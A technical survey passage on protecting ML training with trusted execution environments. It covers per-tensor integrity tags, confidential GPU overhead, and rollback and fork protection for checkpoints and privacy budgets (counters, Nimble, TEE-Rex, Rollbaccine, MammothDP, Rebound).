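Detection takes place while the program reads its data:

1. The controller notices four requests at regular intervals whose lines have the same version number. It records them in a table as the beginning of a tensor.
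2. When the next request falls just past the end of the recorded range, the controller assumes that the line has the same version and starts decrypting it. Meanwhile, it fetches the line's actual version number from memory. If the two agree, it extends the range.
3. In later iterations, requests within the range use the version in the table, and the processor no longer needs to fetch version numbers or go through the tree.

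As the program writes a tensor, the controller marks each line the program has written. Once the program has written every line exactly once, the version number of the whole tensor rises by one. If the program writes a line twice or leaves one out, the controller deletes the entry and goes back to the version numbers for individual lines. Those numbers remain in memory, so on the CPU the method reduces memory traffic but doesn't save the 11% of storage.

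In the simulations, 95% of requests were within a known range by the 20th iteration. With eight threads, Adam's slowdown fell from a factor of 3.65 to a factor of 1.11 after ten iterations. Ten iterations are a negligible part of a training run of many thousands.

The table has 512 entries, and the benefit shrinks when a program uses more tensors than that. A model with 400 weight tensors has 1,600 tensors in the optimizer step, counting gradients, master weights and both moments. Adjacent tensors with the same version could share an entry, so the benefit would depend on how the training program arranges its data in memory.

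### One tag for a whole tensor

The accelerator in TensorTEE keeps a single 56-bit tag for each tensor. It computes a tag for every cache line from the encrypted data, address and version number, and combines them with XOR:

$$T=\mathrm{MAC}_0\oplus\mathrm{MAC}_1\oplus\dots\oplus\mathrm{MAC}_{n-1}.$$

An 80 MB tensor has 1.25 million lines. Their separate tags would take up 8.75 MB, while the combined tag takes up 7 bytes. The accelerator can read the lines in any order, so it can read a matrix in whatever blocks suit the calculation.

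However, each line must enter the sum exactly once. If the accelerator reads a line twice and includes both tags, they cancel out, and an attacker who altered the line both times would escape detection. Such repeated reads can easily happen in image networks, where neighboring blocks overlap.

When a whole tensor has a single tag, the accelerator can't verify any part of the tensor until it has read all of it. Even with one tag per 4 KB, waiting for verification made the simulated accelerator lose 13% of its performance. TensorTEE therefore lets the accelerator use the data while it is still computing the tag, which reduced the loss to 2.5%.

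The accelerator marks each tensor it hasn't verified yet and any result computed from a marked tensor. Before data leaves the accelerator, a barrier in the program delays the transfer until the marks on the tensors involved are gone. The accelerator always verifies program code before running it.

### What an attacker can do before the check finishes

If an attacker alters a working weight in the accelerator's memory during step 101 of a ZeRO-Offload run, the accelerator computes wrong activations and gradients, but the barrier keeps these gradients from reaching the CPU. The master weights and moments in host memory are still those from step 100, so the program can send the accelerator a new copy of the weights and repeat the batch. The attack therefore wastes at most one step. This follows from the design, and Han and colleagues didn't report a test of it. An attacker who does this in every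 step could still stop the run from making progress.

The damage could be greater if the accelerator also ran the optimizer. The wrong gradients would change the master weights and moments without leaving the accelerator, so a barrier placed only before transfers wouldn't stop them. The run might then have to return to a checkpoint, as with late checks of offloaded files. A second barrier before the optimizer step would prevent this.

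Han and colleagues argue that altered data can't be used to steal secrets either, because the accelerator has no operating system and can't write files. This is convincing for models that always read the same addresses in the same order, but less so for models in which the data determines what the accelerator reads. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each word to a few of its many subnetworks. Because TensorTEE encrypts in counter mode, an attacker could flip chosen bits in the number that identifies a subnetwork, see on the bus which address the accelerator reads next, and learn something about the original number before the check fails. TensorTEE leaves hiding access patterns to other methods.

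### Transfers without re-encryption

The CPU and accelerator normally encrypt their memory in different ways. To send a gradient to the CPU, the accelerator has to decrypt it, encrypt it again for the transfer and place it in unprotected memory. The CPU then reverses the process. In simulated training of a medium-sized GPT-2 model, these steps raised the share of time spent on transfers from 12% to 53%, partly because the accelerator couldn't encrypt data for transfer and continue computing at full speed.

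In TensorTEE, both chips use the same key and format, so the encrypted tensor can go directly from one memory to the other. The sender passes the tensor's address, version number and tag through a separate protected channel, and the receiver uses them to decrypt and verify the data. This made transfers 18.7 times faster in the simulation. Because the chips share a key, each needs its own range of addresses to avoid repeating a nonce.

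### Simulated and measured overhead

Hua and colleagues tested their design in a simulator, as did Han and colleagues. Lee and colleagues trained on real GPUs but had to emulate the encryption between them, because NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary drivers. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) measured protection built into an actual Graphcore chip with experimental extensions called ITX.

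| Design | What it trained | How the result was obtained | Running time compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MgX | Four image networks | Simulated | Less than 1% longer |
| TensorTEE | 12 language models with ZeRO-Offload | Simulated | 2.1% longer on average |
| NVIDIA confidential mode, four GPUs | Six image and language models | Real GPUs, emulated encryption | 8.68 times as long on average |
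| ITX | Three image networks | Real chip | 3–58% longer |

The MgX result is least informative about the optimizer. Hua and colleagues used an accelerator that could run networks but not train them, so they approximated the backward pass with a second forward pass and left out the weight update. With Adam, the update needs more memory traffic per calculation than any other part of training.

TensorTEE's 2.1% overhead does include Adam. The models had between 117 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and training was 4.0 times as fast as with SGX-like protection on the CPU and MgX-like protection on the accelerator. But the simulated machine had only one accelerator, so the results don't cover communication between accelerators, and its CPU had eight cores and two memory channels, far fewer than a current server has.

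Later accelerator designs mostly try to further reduce the overhead of tags and encryption. Seculator uses one tag per layer and was 16% faster than the closest earlier design in simulations, but it only runs models that are already trained. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, point out that tags for whole layers cause errors and repeated work when blocks overlap or when two layers divide the same data differently. They analyze the network in advance to choose a block size, combine tags for blocks, tiles and layers, and use one encryption engine instead of several. In simulations, their design was 12.3% faster and 87.6% more energy-efficient than earlier designs.

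### Why confidential GPUs lose so much time

The slowdown that Lee and colleagues found comes from the links between GPUs, which MgX and TensorTEE don't cover. In the type of training they studied, every GPU has a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With $n$ GPUs, each sum takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If the program divides the gradients into $k$ groups, each GPU performs

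$$4k(n-1)$$

encryptions and decryptions per step. For GPT-2-XL, with 142 groups on four GPUs, this makes 1,704.

PyTorch normally divides the gradients into many groups so that it can send some while it computes others. With encryption, the many small transfers made training GPT-2-XL 41.6 times slower. Lee and colleagues increased the group size from 44 to 430 MB. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt and authenticate, but there were only 9 instead of 145, so the total time for encryption and authentication fell by 90%. Training still took 3.03 times as long as without protection on four GPUs, and 1.62 times as long on two.

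These figures probably overstate the problem for large models. GPT-2-XL trained on one example per GPU at a time, so the GPUs had little computation to do during the transfers. In a test with two GPUs that divided the model between them, training took only 21% longer, likely because the GPUs communicated only five times per step. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to smaller exchanges, but dividing a model usually increases the total data sent.

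The emulation seems fairly accurate. On a single H100, it came within 16% of NVIDIA's real confidential mode for image networks and within 1.3% on average for language models. But encryption hardware built into the links could be much faster than the emulated version.

Offloading would add a bottleneck that these tests didn't include, because they kept the training state in GPU memory. Lee and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of 4 GB/s for encryption on the CPU. For 10 billion parameters, ZeRO-Offload moves 20 GB in each direction per step. At that rate, the two transfers would take 10 seconds in total, compared with 1.6 seconds over an unprotected 25 GB/s link. Newer AMD processors can avoid this bottleneck with Trusted I/O, which lets a suitable device access a virtual machine's protected memory directly and encrypts the link in hardware.

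### ITX: checking the expected number on the chip

Graphcore's processor has about 900 MB of memory on the chip, and ITX treats everything outside the chip as untrusted, including the host's CPU. Data enters and leaves the chip in frames of up to 1 KB, each with a 16-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag. Encryption engines on the chip process the frames at the full speed of the PCIe link.

The engines check only that a frame is genuine, so an old frame would pass. To detect replay, the program on the chip also compares each frame's nonce with the expected nonce. The compiler plans every transfer in advance and builds the nonces from the type of data, its stream and the frame's position. As in MgX, the expected nonce comes from the program's own state, not from the data.

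For the largest network, ResNet-110, 64 passes through the training images took 1,123 seconds with ITX and 1,089 without, a difference of 3%. The smallest network took 58% longer, mostly because its run was short. Starting and ending the protected session accounted for nearly all of the extra time, and encryption during training for 4% of it.

Vaswani and colleagues used one chip on a development board that ran below full speed, and they hadn't yet implemented secure resumption from a checkpoint. The networks were small enough to stay on the chip throughout training, so the results don't include offloading traffic. Holding the 160 GB of training state from the 10-billion-parameter example in on-chip memory would take about 180 such chips, and the prototype doesn't encrypt the links between chips.

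## Remembering the newest state across a restart

Version numbers and root hashes detect old data only while the program has them in memory. After a crash, the restarted program has to rebuild its state from storage that the attacker controls. A TEE can seal its state before saving it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same protected program on the same machine can use. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that the program can later confirm that it wrote a sealed file, but not that the file is the most recent one.

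In the earlier example, the operator supplies the checkpoint from step 4,000 after a restart (number 7 below) instead of the newer one from step 5,000 (number 8). *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program can't distinguish such an attack from an ordinary crash, which here would be one soon after step 4,000. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) concludes that if the host is hostile, no protocol can both survive crashes seamlessly and prevent rollback without extra hardware. A record that checkpoint 8 exists has to be kept somewhere outside the attacker's control, such as in a counter on a chip or in the memory of other machines that are still running.

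### A counter that never goes down

A monotonic counter is a hardware counter that anyone with access can raise but nobody can lower or reset. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how most systems use one. For a checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. The program hashes every file in the checkpoint and then hashes those digests together into one digest.
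2. It joins this digest to the counter value, signs the result and stores the signed record beside the checkpoint.
3. After a restart, it checks the record's signature and compares the value in the record with the hardware counter.
4. If the two values are equal, it checks the files against the digest and loads them.

Because one digest covers all the files, a run on thousands of GPUs needs only one counter update per checkpoint, even if every GPU saves its own part. The rule that rejects older checkpoints also stops an engineer from deliberately going back to one, which is the problem Burke and colleagues built Rebound to solve.

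### A crash between saving and counting

The program can't write to the drive and raise the counter in a single operation. An attacker who controls the machine can crash the program between the two steps, so their order matters.

Suppose the program writes checkpoint 8 and crashes before raising the counter from 7 to 8. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a system that adds rollback protection to programs running in SGX. In that system, the saved value and the counter disagree after such a crash, so the program refuses to start. A training run can avoid this by keeping checkpoint 7, which still matches the counter, until the counter has reached 8.

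Keeping the old checkpoint creates a different weakness, however:

1. The attacker crashes the run just after it has saved checkpoint 8, while the counter is still at 7, and keeps a copy of that checkpoint.
2. The run restarts from checkpoint 7, trains again, saves a second checkpoint 8 and raises the counter to 8.
3. The attacker crashes it again and supplies the first checkpoint 8. Its number matches the counter, so the run accepts it.

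The two versions of checkpoint 8 contain about the same amount of training, so in an ordinary run the swap does little harm. It matters more if the engineers changed something in between, for example by removing poisoned data. The program can prevent the swap by skipping a number. After restarting from checkpoint 7, it saves the same state again as checkpoint 9 and raises the counter by two before doing any new work. The abandoned checkpoint 8 then no longer matches. (The program must also accept a checkpoint that is one ahead of the counter, in case it crashes between the two increments.)

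Now suppose the program raises the counter first, the order that *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) gives for existing SGX systems. If it crashes before saving, the counter is at 8 but the newest checkpoint is 7. No checkpoint passes the check, so the run is lost even though nobody tampered with its files. Accepting a checkpoint one behind the counter would prevent this, but it would also let an attacker supply the previous checkpoint after every restart. For training, it is safer to save first and keep the previous checkpoint.

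### Speed, wear and availability

Hardware counters usually store their value in flash memory, which is slow to write and wears out. Hartono and colleagues compare several types:

| Counter | Time for one update | Updates before it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million |
| TPM, a security chip found in most servers | About 25 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| Replay-protected area of an eMMC flash chip | 20 ms | 4.3 billion |
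| ROTE, a counter shared by four servers | 1–3 ms | No limit |

Published speeds differ. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives only about ten updates per second for a TPM, or 100 ms each. The SGX counter would reach its limit after one to three days of continuous use. *Speicher* (2019), a paper on secure storage, similarly reports that such counters wear out within a couple of days.

Intel has since withdrawn SGX's counters, and TDX and SEV-SNP never had any. A program in one of these newer TEEs has to use a TPM, another security device or a counter service on the network.

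Programs that save often can combine several saves into one counter update. CRISP does this in a background thread, so the program doesn't have to wait. Until the update finishes, an attacker can roll back the saves it covers. CRISP therefore also has a function that waits for the update to finish. A training program could call such a function before it deletes an old checkpoint or releases a model.

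### ROTE: counters in the memory of other machines

ROTE replaces the hardware counter with a group of enclaves, as SGX calls its protected areas, on several machines. To record checkpoint 8:

1. The program's enclave sends the number 8 to the other enclaves.
2. Each one keeps the number in its protected memory and confirms it.
3. When enough have confirmed, the program asks the same enclaves for the number again, to make sure they still have it.
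4. The program treats the number as recorded and seals it with the checkpoint. After a restart, it gets the newest number from the group and compares it with the one in the file.

Enough enclaves have confirmed the number when any set of enclaves the program queries later must include at least one of them. In a group of five, three confirmations are enough if the program later queries three enclaves, because any two sets of three share a member.

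Memory doesn't wear out, and an update takes only 1–3 ms. But Keshavarzi and colleagues found that the protocol can get stuck, because the second round needs answers from the same enclaves as the first and one of them may have failed in the meantime. The group also loses all its data if all the machines lose power together. *CoVault* (2022), which describes a system for analyzing personal data, therefore calls for putting the members of such a group in different data centers.

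### Nimble: a ledger with small trusted parts

Cloud providers regularly have to repair and replace machines, but ROTE has no procedure for changing the members of its group. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, presents a service that has one. Nimble keeps ledgers, which are lists that programs can only add entries to, in ordinary cloud storage. For freshness, users have to trust only small programs called endorsers, which run in TEEs on different machines. Each endorser stores the last entry of every ledger and its position, and has no command for reverting to an earlier entry.

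To record checkpoint 8:

1. The training program writes the checkpoint to its usual storage, with the number 8 and a signature.
2. It asks Nimble to add the checkpoint's digest at position 8.
3. An untrusted coordinator writes the entry to cloud storage and sends it to the endorsers.
4. Each endorser checks that its last entry is at position 7, replaces it with the new one and signs the result.
5. The coordinator returns the signatures of a majority of endorsers as a receipt.

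After a restart, the program sends Nimble a new random number. The endorsers sign this number together with the last entry, so the provider can't reuse an old answer. The program then checks that its checkpoint has the right position and digest.

Nimble also handles a crash between saving a checkpoint and recording it in the ledger. If storage has checkpoint 8 but the ledger ends at 7, the program verifies its own signature on the checkpoint and adds the missing entry. If an attacker hides checkpoint 8, the run continues from 7 and later records a new checkpoint 8. The abandoned version then fails the check because its digest doesn't match the one in the ledger. A plain counter can't distinguish the two versions because it records only a number.

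When the provider replaces endorsers, the old ones sign their final state and erase their signing keys. The new ones start only after verifying that a majority of the old ones have done so. With three endorsers, the replacement took 0.8 seconds for 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds for a million, and Nimble couldn't process requests during that time. If a majority of endorsers fails before the provider can replace them, Nimble must either stop or give up its guarantee.

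Angel and colleagues tested Nimble on Microsoft's Azure cloud with endorsers in three data centers. With the ledger in a server's memory, Nimble processed about 50,000 requests per second, each in around 2.5 ms. With the ledger in Azure's replicated table storage, adding an entry typically took 30–40 ms and occasionally 2 seconds, and throughput fell to about 2,600 entries per second.

Chu and colleagues also spent three person-months adding Nimble to HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. With one ledger entry per 100 file operations, some operations became two to three times slower in a stress test, while most data-analysis jobs took about as long as before. But an attacker could roll back up to 100 operations undetected. When they recorded every operation separately, the modified HDFS managed fewer than 100 writes per second.

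Nimble assumes that no TEE is compromised. Suppose endorsers A and B sign checkpoint 8 while endorser C still has 7, and an attacker has broken into A's TEE. After a restart, the attacker can make A sign 7 along with C, which gives the old checkpoint a majority. *Pirateship* (2026) warns that in ledgers that fully trust TEEs, a single compromise could roll back the entire log. Its own ledger adds a second protocol, which checks entries in the background and doesn't depend on every TEE being secure. A compromise can then undo only the entries that this protocol hasn't checked yet.

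### Replicas that forget

ROTE and Nimble depend on machines that remember the newest number, but those machines crash too. A restarted machine could load its own sealed file, which an attacker may have replaced with an old one, or ask the other machines for the newest number. Keshavarzi and colleagues show that simply asking the others isn't safe either. Take three replicas, A, B and C, where two confirmations are enough to record a checkpoint:

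1. The training run sends "the newest checkpoint is 8" to all three. C receives the message first and confirms it.
2. C crashes, loses its memory and asks A and B for the newest number. The message hasn't reached them yet, so C goes back to 7.
3. The message reaches B, which confirms it. The run now has two confirmations and considers checkpoint 8 recorded.
4. The run restarts and asks A and C. Both answer 7, so the run accepts the old checkpoint.

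Only one replica crashed, and nobody altered a message. Keshavarzi and colleagues found similar errors in two published algorithms.

Their own algorithm, TEE-Rex, gives each replica a number that rises whenever the replica restarts. When C requests the newest checkpoint from B, it also sends its new restart number, which B includes in its confirmation to the run. This number shows that C's earlier confirmation dates from before the restart, so the run discards it and requests a new one from C. Because the replicas track each other's restart numbers, they need neither a hardware counter nor trustworthy storage.

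Keshavarzi and colleagues also calculated how many replicas such a system needs. Let $k$ be the largest number of faulty replicas and $r$ the number of these that an attacker can roll back. Let $b$ be the number of healthy replicas that may crash and restart. A system that never returns an old value and always answers eventually is possible only if the number of replicas $n$ satisfies

$$n\ge 2k+\min(b,r)+1.$$

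Three replicas are enough to tolerate one that fails but doesn't roll back. If an attacker can roll back the faulty replica and a healthy one may restart, the system needs four.

This limit assumes that only a fixed number of replicas ever roll back. TEE-Rex tolerates rollbacks of all replicas, as long as each has time to recover before the next one crashes. With four replicas, one can also stay down permanently. If crashes come too quickly, TEE-Rex may stop answering, but it never returns an old value. These results come from mathematical proofs, not measurements. Without crashes, each read or write takes two round trips between the program and the replicas.

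Nimble avoids the error in the example because an endorser that crashes can rejoin only as a new member, after the replacement procedure.

### Two copies of the same run

An attacker can also fork the run by starting the training program twice from the newest checkpoint. Both copies pass the freshness check because checkpoint 8 is the newest. If they also share a key and a nonce counter, they encrypt different data with the same nonces, just as a run does after restoring an old counter.

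Nimble detects the second copy at the next checkpoint. Both copies try to add an entry at position 9, and the endorsers accept only one. The other copy has to discard its work and load the recorded checkpoint. Until then, both can train for a full interval and send out results.

Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) prevent this with leases, which are permissions to run that expire after a set time. A second copy can't start while another has the lease. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) uses a different method for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending in their raw data. Auditors approve each new state of the training program, and an honest auditor never approves two different successors to the same state. Without this rule, the operator could continue twice from one state and compare the results to learn more about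 the devices' private data.

### Rollbaccine: a second copy of the disk

All these systems help a program recognize old data, but the program also needs a copy of the newest data to continue. Rollbaccine, the system by Chu and colleagues, provides one without any change to the program. It is a Linux device-mapper module, like dm-crypt, and sends every disk write to at least one backup machine, which also runs in a TEE:

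1. Rollbaccine encrypts the block, keeps its hash in protected memory, numbers the write and queues it for the backup.
2. It writes the block to the local disk.
3. For an ordinary write, it reports completion without waiting for the backup.
4. If the program has asked for the data to be saved immediately, usually with the fsync command, Rollbaccine waits until the backup has received this write and all earlier ones.

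Ordinary writes don't have to wait because a normal crash can also erase them, so programs already have to cope with losing them.

After a restart, a machine running Rollbaccine fetches the current hashes from the backup, scans its own disk and replaces every block that doesn't match. An attacker might fake a crash so that the user starts a replacement while the original is still running. To prevent this fork, Rollbaccine gives every restarted machine a new identity, and the backup stops working with the old one. If the attacker takes down the primary and all the backups at once, Rollbaccine can't restore the data, but it still won't accept an old disk.

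Chu and colleagues tested Rollbaccine with one backup on Azure machines with SEV-SNP:

| Workload | Effect compared with an unprotected local disk |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database processing transactions | 15% lower throughput, 19% longer delays |
| HDFS file operations | At most 5% lower throughput |
| Simulated web server | Little difference |
| Simulated mail server, which calls fsync every four operations | 71% lower throughput |

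On HDFS writes, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble when Nimble wrote a ledger entry for every operation. For a 600 GB disk, the hashes took up 2.4 GB of memory, or 9.6 MB when most of the hash tree was kept on disk. During recovery, transferring the hashes took 11 seconds and scanning the disk took about 395 seconds, in addition to the one to eleven minutes Azure took to start the machine.

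Rollbaccine would suit checkpoints better than offloaded optimizer state. The test machines had a 10 Gbit/s network, which carries at most 1.25 GB/s. In the 10-billion-parameter example, each step writes 120 GB, which would take at least 96 seconds to send, compared with 36 seconds for the drive transfers on four PCIe Gen4 drives. Sending data in the background doesn't help if the next step produces more before the transfer finishes. A 120 GB checkpoint would take just as long to send, but with several minutes between checkpoints, the transfer can overlap with training.

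### HarborMaster: contradictions between workers

*HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) detects rollbacks by using the dependencies between workers in a distributed job. For example, suppose worker A finishes step 5,000 and sends its gradients to worker B, which uses them. If an attacker then returns A to step 4,000, B's state depends on a result that is no longer in A's history, and this mismatch reveals the rollback.

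In HarborMaster, each worker logs these dependencies and a separate auditing service checks them for contradictions, so the workers don't have to agree on every write before they continue. On confidential virtual machines with SEV-SNP, logging added 8–35% overhead for distributed data processing, and the system still scaled linearly with the number of workers.

Training should create many such dependencies, because workers usually exchange gradients in every step. If an attacker returns a single worker to an old state, that state would conflict with the other workers' logs almost immediately. If the attacker returns all of them to the same step, their states agree, so the auditing service has to keep a record that they had gone further.

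### The cost for a training run

A run that saves a checkpoint every five minutes needs 288 counter updates per day, so even a TPM that wears out after 300,000 updates would last almost three years. The table below compares this run with a program that waits for a counter update after every 1 MiB it writes to the drive, or about 114,000 updates per step in the 10-billion-parameter example. These figures are calculated from the published delays.

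| Method | One update as a share of five minutes | Waiting time per step with an update for every 1 MiB |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | 0.03–0.08% | 2.5–8 hours |
| TPM | 0.008% | 48 minutes |
| ROTE | 0.001% or less | 2–6 minutes |
| Nimble, ledger in memory | 0.001% | 5 minutes |
| Nimble, ledger in Azure table storage | 0.01% | About an hour |

For checkpoints, the delay is negligible with any of these methods, and the GPUs can keep training during the update. For offloaded writes, even the fastest method would take several times as long as the 36-second drive transfer, and the TPM would wear out after 3 to 13 steps. Nimble could process many entries in parallel if each tensor had its own ledger. At 50,000 entries per second, the wait would then fall to about 2.3 seconds per step.

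Larger chunks also reduce the number of updates. With 4 GB chunks, each step needs only 30, which a TPM could finish in 0.75 seconds, although the TPM would wear out after 10,000 to 47,000 steps. But a training run gains little from this, because scratch files don't need protection across a restart.

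## Checkpoints: wanted rollbacks, unwanted repeats and records for auditors

A training system that can identify its newest checkpoint still needs a rule for handling older ones. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to return to an older checkpoint. Repeating a stretch of training usually only wastes GPU time, but if the run has a privacy limit, a repeat can expose the data the limit is meant to protect. Auditors may also want evidence of every checkpoint the run passed through.

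### Encrypted copies with and without freshness

Some early systems for secure training did not protect saved state from rollback. *Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) trained image models inside an SGX enclave. After every iteration, the enclave copied the weights to persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power and is nearly as fast as ordinary memory. It encrypted each copy with AES-GCM, using random nonces and 16-byte tags. In tests with real persistent memory but simulated SGX, saving was 3.2 times as fast as with a solid-state drive, and restoring was 3.7 times as fast. When the researchers killed the process nine times during a 500-iteration run, the loss closely followed that of an uninterrupted run.

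The stated goals were confidentiality and integrity, not freshness. After a restart, the enclave decrypts the copy it finds and continues from the iteration number stored with it. An operator who kept the copy from iteration 100 could put it back at iteration 400, and the enclave would accept it. In the published pseudocode, the enclave also encrypts each layer separately and stores the iteration number unencrypted. An attacker could therefore combine layers from different iterations, or set the number to the last iteration so that training ends immediately with an unfinished model.

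*SECURETF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) does include freshness. The system runs the TensorFlow training library in SGX enclaves on several machines. It splits files into chunks, and the enclave holds the data for checking them. A separate service attests the enclaves, gives them their keys and tracks changes to the data to detect rollbacks. This service also needs rollback protection, for which Quoc and colleagues refer to separate work. Users can also run the service on a server they control.

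Both systems trained on CPUs, in enclaves with about 94 MB of usable protected memory. That is less than a thousandth of the 160 GB of training state in the 10-billion-parameter example, so the systems are mainly of historical interest.

### When repeating a run is the attack

Differentially private training adds random noise so that the finished model reveals very little about whether the data contained a particular person's record. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

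$$\Pr[M(X)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in S]+\delta.$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, one record barely changes the probability of any result. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Every run on the same data leaks a little more information, so the data owners set a total limit, called the privacy budget. The program subtracts each run's privacy loss from the budget and does not train when too little is left.

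The remaining privacy budget is part of the saved state, which makes it a target for rollback. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack. The program trains, releases the result and seals the reduced budget. The operator then restores the sealed file from before the run and starts the program again. Because the restored file contains the earlier budget, the program trains again with new noise. If the noise in one released number has standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging the number over $k$ runs reduces that to $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, which is a tenth of $\sigma$ for 100 runs.

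Blocking the release of a second result is not enough if the operator can time the program. Kirschte and colleagues trained models on tiny datasets with and without one extra record, at $\varepsilon=0.1$. An attacker who knew only the running time could identify 29% of the runs on one dataset while wrongly flagging 0.2% of the runs on the other. If the attacker saw only the model instead, the definition above would limit the 29% to about 0.22%, ignoring $\delta$.

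The training code became 1.6 to 69 times slower when it was rewritten so that its memory accesses and running time depend much less on the data. Some leakage remains, because training on more records takes longer. The number of runs therefore has to stay limited even if the operator never sees their results. ElephantDP, an earlier defense, doesn't enforce such a limit because it trains first and records the spent budget afterwards. The operator can time the training, kill the program before it saves anything, and start over as often as they like.

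### Recording the input before training on it

MammothDP reverses the order. Before it trains, the program records which data it is about to use, in the form of a hash chain:

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1}\,\|\,d_n),\qquad h_0=0.$$

Here $d_n$ is the data for the $n$th training call. A TPM holds only the newest chain value. The sealed state on disk contains the model, the remaining budget, a random seed, the password for the TPM entry and the chain value that belongs to this state. A training call then proceeds as follows:

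1. The program receives $d_n$, unseals the state and compares its chain value with the one in the TPM. If they differ, it stops.
2. It seals a copy of $d_n$ on the disk.
3. It computes $h_n$ and writes it to the TPM.
4. It trains on $d_n$ and subtracts the cost from the budget.
5. It seals the new model, the new budget and $h_n$ as the new state.

If the operator later restores an older state, its chain value no longer matches the one in the TPM. If the program crashes during step 4, the TPM already holds $h_n$, while the newest state contains $h_{n-1}$. A recovery routine hashes $h_{n-1}$ together with the saved input and continues only if the result equals $h_n$. The program can repeat the interrupted call, but it can't train on any other input from that state. The repeat uses the same seed and therefore the same noise, so the operator can't average out the noise by comparing the two runs.

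With a plain counter, recording first and saving later could leave a run with no acceptable state after a crash. The hash chain avoids this because it identifies the one input the program may reuse.

The operator could also delete the state and pretend the system had never run. But the program needs a random contribution from every data owner to start, and honest owners send theirs only once, so one honest owner is enough to prevent this attack.

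Other implementations would need to handle two details carefully. The pseudocode passes the same seed to every training call, so the program has to derive different noise for each new input, for example by hashing the seed together with $h_n$. Otherwise, an attacker might cancel the noise by subtracting one result from another. The chain also covers only the inputs, not the resulting state. GPU training is usually not repeatable to the last bit, so repeating a step after a crash could produce a slightly different state that also matches $h_n$. MammothDP avoids this problem because it runs on CPUs and trains boosted decision trees, sequences of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

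Rollback protection took 0.5 seconds at initialization and 5 seconds for each training call or recovery. Most of that time went into authenticating the TPM's messages, while sealing took a millisecond. If a neural-network run made one training call per optimizer step, 10,000 steps would take almost 14 extra hours. With one call every five minutes, the overhead would be 1.7%.

### Going back on purpose

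Engineers may want to return to an earlier checkpoint because the loss has suddenly risen or they have found a faulty GPU or bad data. A program that accepts only the newest checkpoint would refuse to load it. Turning the check off for one restart would allow the rollback, but it would also let whoever controls the storage choose which old checkpoint the program gets.

Rebound, the system by Burke and colleagues, records a return to an earlier version as a new version. A trusted service called the reference monitor keeps three records on untrusted storage: a list of all file versions with their digests, a list of named snapshots, and a log of who changed what and why. Each record is an append-only Merkle tree. The monitor hashes the three roots together and signs the result together with the current counter value, so one up-to-date signed value is enough to verify the whole history.

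Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The one from step 9,000 is version 9, the one from step 10,000 is version 10, and the counter is at 10. The loss has jumped, and the engineers want to go back:

1. An engineer asks the monitor to restore version 9 and gives a reason. The monitor logs the request.
2. The monitor confirms that the engineer has permission. It then checks against the current root that version 9 exists and that nobody has barred it.
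3. It adds version 11 to the list, with the same digest as version 9 and a note of where it came from.
4. It logs the completion and signs the new root with counter value 11.
5. It saves the signed root and raises the counter from 10 to 11.

The run now loads version 11, which contains the state from step 9,000. When it reaches step 10,000 again, it saves version 12. If an attacker presents version 10 as the newest, the check fails because the version counter is already higher. The version number only increases, even though Adam's step counter returns to 9,000. If the engineers also want to skip the batches that came before the jump, they can change the data position and save the result as another version, which also logs the change.

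Some values should not be rolled back with the rest of the state. The steps from 9,000 to 10,000 have already used private data, and the decision to discard them may depend on that data, so it is safest to keep their privacy loss counted against the privacy budget. A nonce counter must not go back either, or the program would encrypt new data with old nonces. Rebound can restore selected files instead of a whole snapshot, so a run could keep the budget and the nonce counter in files left out of the restore.

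The monitor bars a version by adding a record called a tombstone. For example, if the engineers find poisoned data in the batches between steps 9,000 and 10,000, they can bar version 10 and delete its files. The version's entry and the reason for barring it remain in the records. An attacker can't hide the tombstone by supplying an older list, because the monitor checks every list against the newest root.

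None of this helps if the old files are gone, and keeping ten checkpoints of the 10-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 TB. A hostile insider with permission to order rollbacks can still do so, though not secretly. Burke and colleagues don't specify who should have that permission, but they suggest that barring a version could require approval from two of three people.

Rebound's evaluation used software releases, so applying its results to training is an extrapolation. Returning to an earlier release took about 20 seconds, less than one of which was due to Rebound. After 100 releases of 25 files each, an operation took 0.5–1 second per file. At that rate, a checkpoint with a single digest would need at most about a second, or 0.3% of a five-minute interval. If 1,000 GPUs each saved a file with its own entry, the operations would take 8 to 17 minutes per checkpoint, so the program should first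 combine the digests into one.

### Evidence for someone outside

An auditor who trusts the hardware and the monitor can accept Rebound's log as evidence. An authentication tag proves nothing to an outsider who doesn't trust the key holder, because the same secret key creates and checks it. After a run, the trainer could invent a more favorable history and compute a valid tag for every checkpoint in it. Digital signatures let anyone check who signed a record, but the trainer could also sign an invented history.

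The trainer therefore has to commit to the checkpoints by handing over a digest of them before knowing which ones the auditor will examine. A single hash tree root, or the last value of a hash chain, is enough to commit to thousands of checkpoints. The auditor then selects some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results.

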